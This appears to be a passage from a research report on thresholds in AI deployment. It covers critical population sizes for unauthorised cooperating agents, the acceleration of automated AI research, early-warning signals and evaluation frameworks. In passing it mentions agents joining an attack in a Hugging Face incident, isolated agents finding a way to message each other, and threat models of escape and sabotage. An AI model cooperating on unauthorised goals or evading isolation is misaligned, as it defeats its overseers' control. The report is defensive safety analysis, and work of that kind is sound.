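Other evidence supports the general shape of the curve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power a model used, with no plateau. But the extra computing power gave one agent more time to think, whereas added agents would also have to share what they find.

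N also counts only the agents that cooperate on the unauthorised goal, so deploying 10,000 well-behaved agents does not increase N. In the Hugging Face incident, only a small share of the agents in the test joined the attack.

### When new agents keep arriving

*Detecting Shadow AI*, which models unapproved software inside companies, has a simpler growth condition. Some of that software is AI agents that create more of it. Let σ be the rate at which each agent creates new items, φ the share of items that are agents, and δ the share that the company removes each month. The amount of unapproved software grows exponentially if σφ is above δ. This matches the condition for agents that don't cooperate, with σφ in place of *a*s and δ in place of μ, so this model has no critical population size either.

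Below that threshold, the stock doesn't die out, because employees keep creating new items with their agents. If each employee creates ρ items per month, the stock settles at ρ/(δ − σφ) per employee. With ρ at 0.5 and σφ at 0.10, a removal rate δ of 15% leaves 10 items per employee, and a rate of 11% leaves 50. A company's stock could therefore rise well before the company crossed the threshold.

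A steady supply of newcomers would be more dangerous if the agents cooperated. Suppose five new agents joined in every interval of Crawley and Tanaka's example, with *a* = 1 and μ = 0.2, for some outside reason, such as a company launching more of them. Without newcomers, any population below 463 shrinks on average, but never by more than about 4.9 agents per interval. Five newcomers per interval would therefore be just enough to carry the population past that critical size eventually, even if it started from zero. This means that keeping each new batch small is not a reliable defence if earlier batches are still active.

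### Population pacing and ecological red teaming

Crawley and Tanaka propose two safety practices. In population pacing, a developer increases the number of agents gradually, measures how their abilities change at each size, and keeps deployments below the estimated critical size. Because a more capable model has a lower threshold, the developer has to repeat the estimate for every new generation. In ecological red teaming, testers check whether a population of agents can grow in a controlled environment. Ordinary red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, usually keeps the number of agents fixed.

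Someone who made the right measurements would see the threshold approaching. In the example, success rises by two percentage points with each doubling of the group, from 10% with 16 agents to 18% with 256. An evaluator who knew that the break-even rate was 20% would see that the next doubling was dangerous. But measuring success at 256 agents with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 1,500 attempts, or nearly 400,000 agent runs.

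The break-even rate is harder to measure because it depends on the outside world as well as the model. A laboratory can test how often agents break into a practice network, but not how quickly thousands of real companies would notice the agents and shut them down. If the break-even rate were 15% rather than 20%, the critical size would be about 80, and a deployment of 256 agents that looked safe would exceed it.

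Defenders can use the same sensitivity to raise the threshold without changing the model. They can shut down unauthorised agents sooner, which raises μ, or limit how much computing power a stolen account can buy, which lowers *a*. Raising the break-even rate from 20% to 30% would increase the critical size from 463 to about 21,000. If the population lost agents at least as fast as a successful attempt could add them, it couldn't grow at any size.

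## When would AI-driven AI research sustain its own acceleration?

AI systems already write code, analyse papers and generate training data for the companies that build them. Better AI speeds up this research, which in turn leads to better AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI took over the research completely while the supply of computer chips stayed fixed. All further progress would then have to come from software, in which they include training methods, data and model design.

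Better software would let the same chips do more research, which would speed up progress. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress would accelerate only if the extra research more than made up for this added difficulty.

### Returns to research

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If A is software performance and E is cumulative research effort, A is proportional to Eʳ.

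Suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware, so that doubling A also doubles the amount of research done each month. The next doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one, but the AI researchers now work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes as long as the previous one multiplied by

2^(1/r − 1)

This factor is below 1 when r is above one, so the doublings come faster and faster. When r is below one, they come more and more slowly. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the formula gives:

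| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 16 years | about 1,000 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 2 years | 25 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 10 months | 7 months | 6 years |
| 2.0 | 8 months | 3 months | 3 years |

The second doubling takes only four months longer when r is 0.8 than when it is 1.25, but the first ten doublings take 25 years instead of six.

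The returns to research, r, and the reproduction number, R, both have a threshold at one. An outbreak dies out when R is below one, but software keeps improving when r is below one, though at a falling rate. r also can't stay above one forever, because improvements to software on a fixed set of chips must eventually run out.

Eth and Davidson emphasise that ordinary improvements in AI would be enough for this acceleration once they fed back into research, without a sudden jump in what AI can do. Regulators who tracked only computing power would see no change, because in this scenario computing power is constant.

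### Estimating r

If software performance and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of software performance divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson take software growth rates from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and use the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort. In one of their examples, image-recognition systems in 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computing power that 2012 systems needed for the same results, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If research effort had doubled every 20 months over the same period, r would be 1.33, whereas a doubling every 12 months would give an r of 0.8.

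Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above one. If that is right, the first AI systems able to do all AI research might produce far more advanced ones within months, even without extra chips.

One weakness of this estimate is that researchers also had more computing power for experiments each year, so some of the progress credited to them may have come from the chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which software progress is proportional to

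labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

With computing power fixed, doubling the labour produces only 0.55 of a doubling in total effort, so r would have to be above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for the loop to sustain its acceleration. But doubling software performance may more than double the labour, because AI researchers could have better ideas as well as work faster. If each doubling of software performance brought two doublings of labour, r would need to be only about 0.9.

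If a doubling of software performance brings *a* doublings of labour, and a doubling of labour brings *b* doublings of total effort, progress accelerates when *a* × *b* × *r* is above one. An estimate of *r* alone is therefore not enough to tell whether progress will accelerate.

### Why the effect comes late

Until automation is complete, people and AI share the work. Suppose AI does a share f of the work, measured by how long people used to take over it, and does that share s times as fast. If people do the rest at their usual speed, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

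1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of work done by AI, f | Speed-up if s = 10 | Speed-up if s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

If f rose by ten percentage points a year and s was 100, research would be twice as fast after five years, nine times as fast after nine and 100 times as fast after ten. The last percentage point alone would take research from 50 to 100 times its original speed. A plot of the share of automated work would be a straight line throughout.

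As in any partly automated work, the part that people still do limits the overall speedup to 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of the work that AI does. When AI does half the work, increasing its speed from 100 times to a million times human speed makes almost no difference. Waiting for computers can limit the speedup in the same way. If a training run takes two months and AI can't shorten it, those two months count toward the share that AI doesn't speed up, even if nobody is working on the project. Eth and Davidson treat slow training runs and scarce computing power as the two main obstacles to a software loop, but they note that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for both training and experiments.

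Full automation could make research much faster even if r is below one. Eth and Davidson expect that companies could soon run many more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then jump to a higher speed and gradually slow down, so a burst of progress wouldn't prove that the loop could sustain itself.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI is already speeding up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark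 scores into one number.

On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

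Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low and exaggerated the speed-up. The evidence also mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure or the analysis of bottlenecks.

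Much of the acceleration was invisible from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could suggest that the pace was unchanged except for a single step up with Claude Mythos. That interpretation is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included.

A doubled pace of AI progress may also hide a much larger increase in researchers' output. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that capability depends on both training compute and software, so if training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress uses up the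 easy discoveries sooner, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

Tadepalli disagrees about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the pace of software progress takes a 3.5-fold rise in labour alone, but only a twofold rise if computing power for research also doubles. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for growth in computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Software alone cannot sustain an acceleration that depends on buying more chips every year.

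### A break in OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's data show a sharper change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

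Either AI-driven research or a backlog of earlier research could explain the break. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the backlog is the whole explanation, the line should flatten after OpenAI has used it up, whereas it should keep getting steeper if AI research is accelerating itself.

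When loss falls seven times as fast, capability doesn't necessarily grow seven times as fast. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

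### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has set a policy threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects capability to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI.

In August 2026 Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

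According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement appeared in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Cotra interpreted METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Including expected progress in the definition was sensible because the measurements are so imprecise. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes two, so waiting for a clear measurement could have taken a long time. But a factor of two doesn't mark the start of a self-sustaining loop, which could begin at any speed. Research could run at twice its old speed with r still well below one.

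### Can AI do the parts that remain?

The evidence on AI's research skill is mixed. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson reported that the best AI systems could outperform human experts on some AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, but that people did better with more time. That comparison is more than a year and a half old, and newer models can work on much longer tasks.

Narayanan reports in a Substack note that his research found AI agents doing open-ended research were limited in creativity, judgement and other areas. He accepts that AI could overcome these limits soon. He also discusses a chart in which Anthropic grades how far AI has automated its research tasks. Level 5, which he takes to mean that AI handles a task with full autonomy, was still at 0%.

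Judgement about which experiments to run matters a great deal, because a shortage of computing power for experiments is one of the main reasons to doubt that AI-driven research would sustain its own acceleration. An AI researcher that could learn the same amount from half the computing power would be in much the same position as one with twice as many chips.

An AI system could be excellent at choosing the next experiment and still poor at inventing a new approach. If so, humans would still have to do the inventing, and their slower pace would limit the overall speed-up.

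### Diminishing returns and human bottlenecks

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the feedback is far too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates its strength at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining. Naam argues that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources because ideas get harder to find, and that the data showed no sign of acceleration.

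METR's results, published about six weeks later, are a good reply to the last point but don't refute the others. If Cotra is right that researchers had to become about ten times as productive to double the pace, returns are diminishing steeply. She also calculates that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, which is close to one of Naam's arguments.

After going through the loop stage by stage in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks that improvements in AI add much more research labour than he had believed, and that research effort produces somewhat more progress. METR's finding also counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too, but it doesn't rule out a limit at several times today's pace. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before but says it "could still go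 either way".

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project revised their forecasts further. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) calculates from METR's figures that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They now expect AI that outperforms a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. An error that large is a good reason to distrust earlier forecasts of slow progress, but also to be cautious about a new forecast based mainly on one heavily redacted assessment.

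Narayanan makes a different objection in his aisnakeoil note. He predicts that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs won't cause a sudden change, because people will still do the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams, yet those teams release software only moderately faster and the benefit to users is unclear. He also warns that researchers who all use similar models may converge on similar ideas, so individuals could produce more while the field advances more slowly.

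This is the gap-filling argument applied to research, and it depends on how much of the work AI can't speed up. If that work, which falls between tasks, took up 30% of researchers' time before AI, the speed-up formula limits research to 3.3 times its former speed. At 2%, the limit is 50 times, which would leave very little time for anyone else to react. Cotra's tenfold estimate would require the share to be no more than 10% already. Narayanan's example suggests that it is much larger in software companies, but AI laboratories may differ, and neither figure comes from measuring this work directly.

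Narayanan also thinks the human bottleneck is worth keeping because it lets people stay in control. He sees whether f reaches 100% as partly a choice, and he would aim regulation at research that runs in a closed loop without people.

### Faster or self-sustaining?

A single speedup can't show that AI-driven AI research sustains its own acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a new emphasis on reinforcement learning, so a better method may explain it without any AI-driven research. The speedup was about as large as the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic credited human research when it first saw its own curve bend upwards, with Claude Mythos Preview.

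After a one-off improvement, the pace of progress should settle at its new level, whereas in a self-sustaining loop it should keep rising even without more chips or staff. If three successive doublings of software performance took six, five and then four months with the same computing power and number of people, that would be strong evidence of a loop, provided that AI was already doing all the research.

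Without that condition, rising automation could produce the same pattern. When AI works at 100 times human speed, raising its share of the work from 90% to 99% makes research more than five times as fast, whether r is above or below one. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to hold AI's share constant or wait until people were doing none of the work, by which time the loop would already be running.

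## Do warning signs appear before a threshold is crossed?

Most systems face small disturbances all the time. A storm stirs up a lake, or a few of a company's AI agents pick up a fault, and after a while the system returns to normal. As a system approaches some thresholds, this recovery takes longer and longer, which scientists call critical slowing down. In principle, people can measure this slowing without knowing where the threshold is.

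*Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) compares the system to a ball in a well. The well flattens as the threshold approaches, so the ball takes longer to roll back to the bottom after each knock.

### The simplest model

Let x(t) be the system's distance from its normal state at step t. In the simplest model,

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

where a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. Half of a disturbance has gone after ln(½)/ln(a) steps. To find the variance of x, suppose each step adds new noise with variance σ². Multiplying x by a multiplies its variance by a², so once the variance V has settled, V = a²V + σ², which gives

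V = σ² / (1 − a²)

| a | Half-life of a disturbance | Variance compared with the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 step | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 50 times |

At a = 1, disturbances never fade. The two standard warning signals are rising variance and rising autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the one before it. In this model, the autocorrelation equals a.

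The model also fits faults in a network below its percolation threshold. Each round, an extra burst of faulty agents shrinks on average to *R* times its previous size, so *R* corresponds to *a* in the model.

### A lake and its neighbour

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) suggested in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that early-warning signals might work across a wide class of systems, including ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, then tested these signals on a whole lake.

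Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass. Carpenter and colleagues added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in the summer of 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 there were about 1,300 young, which grew up to eat the small fish. By August 2010 the lake resembled a neighbouring lake that the researchers had left alone, where bass already dominated.

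Floating sensors measured chlorophyll every five minutes to track how much algae the water contained. In the altered lake, the variance in chlorophyll was high for most of 2009 and early 2010. Recovery from small disturbances nearly stopped in July 2009, more than a year before the change was complete. The neighbouring lake had the same weather, so the weather can't easily explain the difference between the lakes.

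This is good evidence that the signals can appear outside a computer model. However, the food web was already reorganising when they appeared, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone could still have stopped the change. Carpenter and colleagues designed it to make the signals as easy as possible to detect, with slow change and frequent measurements. *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports Carpenter's caution that the method needs intense, continuous monitoring.

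### The Atlantic dispute

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Several recent studies found warning signals in ocean records and concluded that the circulation may be approaching collapse. Critics reply that slow natural fluctuations or changing outside conditions could produce the same signals (*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, 2026).

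Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, adds that researchers may be measuring the wrong thing. In several climate models, the strength of the Atlantic overturning circulation gives no warning before the circulation collapses. Researchers who searched simulated collapses for regions and variables with rising variability found about as many with falling variability. Even a real signal might precede only a partial shutdown. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, built a simple model in which it is hard to tell from the signals whether a partial or full collapse is coming, or when.

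Warning signals are attractive because they don't require a detailed model of the system. But researchers need one to know what a signal means, a problem Lohmann calls a "catch-22".

In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss the Atlantic Ocean circulation. Their report, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026), records broad agreement that the warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, partly because of false alarms. Although they doubted the signals, the participants broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken as the planet warms.

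### False alarms

A warning sign is useful only if it appears more often in systems that are about to change than in those that aren't. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) checked this with ten beehives in northern Italy. Five had heavy mite infestations and eventually collapsed, while treatment kept the other five nearly free of mites. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes.

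Each score below is roughly the chance that a signal ranks a collapsing hive as more endangered than a surviving one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Signal | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose before a collapse, but they also rose in healthy hives. The plain average did slightly better. With so few hives, a signal with no predictive value could easily score anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, so even the 0.66 may be luck.

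The theory may still be correct. Mathematical models of bee colonies do slow down near collapse, but in simulations the signals took about 1,600 days of data to become statistically significant, and one year of data was never enough.

Even a fairly good warning signal produces mostly false alarms when few systems are close to a threshold. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agent networks are close to one, and a signal flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It would flag 40 networks that are close and 190 that aren't, so only 17% of the alarms would be right.

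### Choosing cases that collapsed

Much of the early evidence for warning signs came from past collapses, such as sudden changes in the ancient climate. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed why such evidence can mislead. Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that shrink to zero if they fall below a critical size. Conditions stayed constant, so no population was moving towards a threshold, but 266 collapsed by chance.

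Boettiger and Hastings then found that variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise just before these collapses than in identical populations that survived. A population that collapses by chance has to suffer several losses in quick succession, and such a run looks like slow recovery. At the time, though, the population was still more likely to recover than to collapse. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), a follow-up, found that any unusually large swing could mislead in the same way, even if no collapse followed.

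Fitting a specific model of an approaching threshold did better, with no false detections among the 266. Boettiger and Hastings warn, however, that the same problem can affect this approach. Experiments like the one on the lake avoid it because researchers choose the system before they know what will happen to it. Anyone searching records of past AI incidents for warning signs would have to search quiet periods just as carefully.

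### Signals that come late or never

Chance collapses give no true warning because nothing is changing beforehand. Some other systems fail because conditions change faster than they can adjust, even though they could survive the same changes if they happened slowly. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean* (2026) reports research from Utrecht University suggesting that the Atlantic circulation may fail this way, so the speed of warming matters as well as the amount. A system's recovery from small disturbances may not slow down before such a failure.

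Fast growth can also delay the warning signs. In one of Lohmann's simulations, the control variable moved steadily past a threshold, but variance and autocorrelation didn't rise sharply until long afterward, just before the system jumped. The simulation also had 10,000 runs to average over, while a real observer has only one.

If each step in the simple model is a day, a disturbance at a = 0.99 takes ten weeks to fade by half, so measuring the recovery takes many months. A company that doubles its number of agents every month could be far beyond the threshold before it had enough data.

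The signal may also be hard to find in a system with many parts. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that when several variables interact, the signal in any one of them may not behave as the simple model predicts.

### Estimating R from cascade sizes

Networks offer a more direct signal. Below the percolation threshold the mean cascade contains 1/(1 − R) cases, so

R = 1 − 1/(mean cascade size)

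The estimate can be no more accurate than the records it is based on. The examples below assume that the number of new cases each case causes follows a Poisson distribution.

| What happens to the records | True R | Mean size recorded | Estimated R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Operators reset the system after ten rounds of spread | 0.99 | 10.5 | 0.90 |
| Operators reset the system after ten rounds of spread | 1.10 | 18.5 | 0.95 |
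| The records leave out the largest cascades | 1.50 | 2.7 | 0.63 |
| Nobody notices faults that don't spread | 0.50 | 3.5 | 0.72 |

The formula can never give a value above one, so it can't be used to detect a network that has already crossed the threshold. An operator who discards huge outbreaks as freak events could conclude that a network with an R of 1.5 is very safe. Resets can also produce a low estimate. They do limit the spread while they continue, but the estimate doesn't measure what would happen without them.

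Mistakes in linking cases can make estimates of R too low or too high. If investigators record one cascade of 30 cases as three unrelated cascades of ten, they will estimate R at 0.90 instead of 0.97. If a bad tool causes 30 agents to fail independently and investigators count the failures as one cascade, they will overestimate R.

Even complete records can give a misleading estimate of R when large cascades are rare. At R = 0.99, the true mean is 100 cases per cascade, but about half of all cascades stop after one or two cases. A typical set of 20 cascades would have a mean of only about 30, which gives an estimated R of 0.97. This error of 0.02 makes the distance to the threshold seem three times as large as it is.

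### Tests on AI training

Some neural networks memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly start getting new examples right. Researchers call this grokking. Accuracy on the training examples is already perfect before this change, so it gives no warning of it.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tested a different kind of signal by training two copies of a model on the same two small batches of data in opposite orders. The distance between the resulting models, adjusted for the size of the training steps, measures how curved the path of learning has become. Xu counted a warning when this measure reached ten times its early level and passed a fixed minimum.

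The models had at most about 1.5 million parameters. In one task they translated commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and in the other they tracked how deeply brackets were nested. A warning came before grokking in all 15 bracket runs that grokked and in 11 of the 12 command runs that did. Artificially increasing the measure made grokking happen sooner on both tasks, but too large an increase prevented it on the command task.

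The signal was much worse at showing when grokking would happen. In three bracket runs with the same settings, the warning came at step 200 every time, but grokking came at steps 600, 1,000 and 1,400.

Xu also reports no false positives, on the grounds that none of six comparison runs grokked. But a false positive would be a run where the warning appeared and grokking never followed, so the lack of grokking doesn't rule one out. A companion paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), acknowledges that its signals could not predict which arithmetic tasks a model would grok. The size of this measure distinguished those tasks from the others only in hindsight.

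Critical slowing down may not occur before grokking, and Xu's signal is not an example of it. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the randomness of training eventually knocks a model out of a stable but poor solution. If so, grokking is a chance jump, like the collapses that Boettiger and Hastings simulated.

Other possible signals appear too late to serve as warnings. In *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025), the length of a language model's solutions varied most just as its accuracy jumped. Hong and Hong found that their small model briefly made more errors during its transition, and suggested using such changes to anticipate jumps in ability, but did not test this.

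*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, points out that an ability can appear suddenly even when the mechanism behind it develops gradually. Testing a half-trained model's behaviour is therefore a poor way to predict what the finished model can do. This is a good reason to keep looking for internal signals such as Xu's, which still need to be tested on large models.

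### Tests on groups of agents

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for critical slowing down in simulated communities of GPT-4o agents. The agents worked in factories, shared or stole resources, and dropped out if they ran short. In some communities, about half of the agents had instructions to reject a particular value.

For each kind of community, Zhang and colleagues estimated a stable population size that it tended to return to and a critical size below which it tended to collapse. The gap between these sizes measures how safe the community is from collapse. The last column shows their autocorrelations converted into half-lives using the simple model.

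| Value that agents rejected | Gap (agents) | Autocorrelation | Half-life (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 16 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 46 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 63 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 99 |

As the theory predicts, recovery was slower in the communities closer to collapse. But the study compared different communities rather than following any one of them towards a threshold, so it doesn't show that the signal would have come in time. The communities also started with between 3 and 33 agents, and a steady drift towards the usual size would raise autocorrelation even in a healthy community.

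None of these studies concerns firms adopting AI, where the scarcity of data would be a serious obstacle. Five years of quarterly surveys give only 20 measurements. If the true autocorrelation were 0.9, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish 0.9 from 0.99.

### Which thresholds could give warning?

Critical slowing down requires a system that keeps returning to a normal state until it reaches the threshold. Faults spreading from agent to agent fit well. As R approaches one, cascades get larger and take longer to die out, and faults may be common enough to provide plenty of data. Cooperating agents also fit, because in Crawley and Tanaka's model a population below its critical size shrinks by a smaller percentage the closer it is to that size.

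Some adoption cascades could also give warning. According to Granovetter's equation, adding one person who will riot regardless of others to a large crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve increases the final number of rioters by about 1.3 when the standard deviation is 10, by 3.6 at 12 and by 11 at 12.2, just before participation jumps to nearly everyone. An observer could notice this growing response, but only by watching many similar crowds or disturbing the same one repeatedly. Near the upper edge of Watts's cascade window, an observer would see little warning, because almost every shock dies out at once until one spreads across the network.

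Long tasks and competition between technologies don't show slower recovery as a warning sign before a threshold. An agent that fails a 100-step task isn't recovering from a disturbance, and horses don't take longer to replace as tractors improve. The useful measurements are accuracy per step for long tasks and the remaining gap in cost or quality for competing technologies. AI-driven research also has no normal state to return to, since software keeps improving on both sides of the threshold.

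A sudden change in the links may give no warning. Before OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to share messages, no fault could pass between them, so every cascade would have had only one case and the estimate of R would have been zero.

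## How can evaluators look for a threshold before it is crossed?

Current rules for advanced AI are mostly based on what a single model can do or how much computing power was used to train it. Many impact thresholds depend on other factors, such as how agents are connected, how many copies cooperate, and how much people rely on AI. To find these thresholds in advance, evaluators need measurements that the rules rarely require.

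### What current rules watch

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act use a cutoff of 10²⁶. A model's training compute is the same whether its developer runs a hundred copies or a million. The EU law partly accounts for scale, because the European Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff, using criteria that include how many businesses and people use it, but the number of users doesn't show whether their agents exchange files.

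These laws build on safety frameworks that AI companies had already written for themselves, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In July 2026 a new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect, with four thresholds for "capability or usage":

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could stand in for the few specialists who can develop new weapons of this kind.
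- People rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and enough skill at acting alone and in secret to commit serious sabotage.
- AI could replace the company's whole research staff, or double the pace of AI progress.

The sabotage threshold covers dependence on AI only because dependence gives an AI system more opportunities to do damage. It doesn't cover people losing their own skills, and it gives no figure for how much reliance is too much. None of the four thresholds includes a count of copies or of links between agents.

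The research threshold concerns a company's overall progress as well as its models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic said in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. An evaluator who tested only the newest model would have had no reason to report a crossing.

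OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into tiers by what they can do in cyberattacks, weapons development and escaping human control. The closest it comes to describing a growing population is an example from the highest tier for loss of control, where a model can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This example describes a model's ability rather than a number of copies. The company's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, leaves autonomous replication, meaning an AI system's ability to copy itself, among the topics that need more research.

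Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses model capability levels. A commentary on the latest update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as an improvement but says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

A company could connect 10,000 copies of an approved model to each other without changing the model's training compute or capability tier. If the resulting network crossed a percolation threshold, neither measure would show it.

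### A search procedure

A search for thresholds should start with the consequence that people fear, since that determines which measurements are relevant.

1. Name the consequence precisely. "One fault reaches a tenth of our agents" is something an evaluator can test for, while "the agents get out of hand" is not.
2. Propose a mechanism and at least one rival explanation. If many agents fail together, for example, they may be copying each other or they may all depend on the same broken tool.
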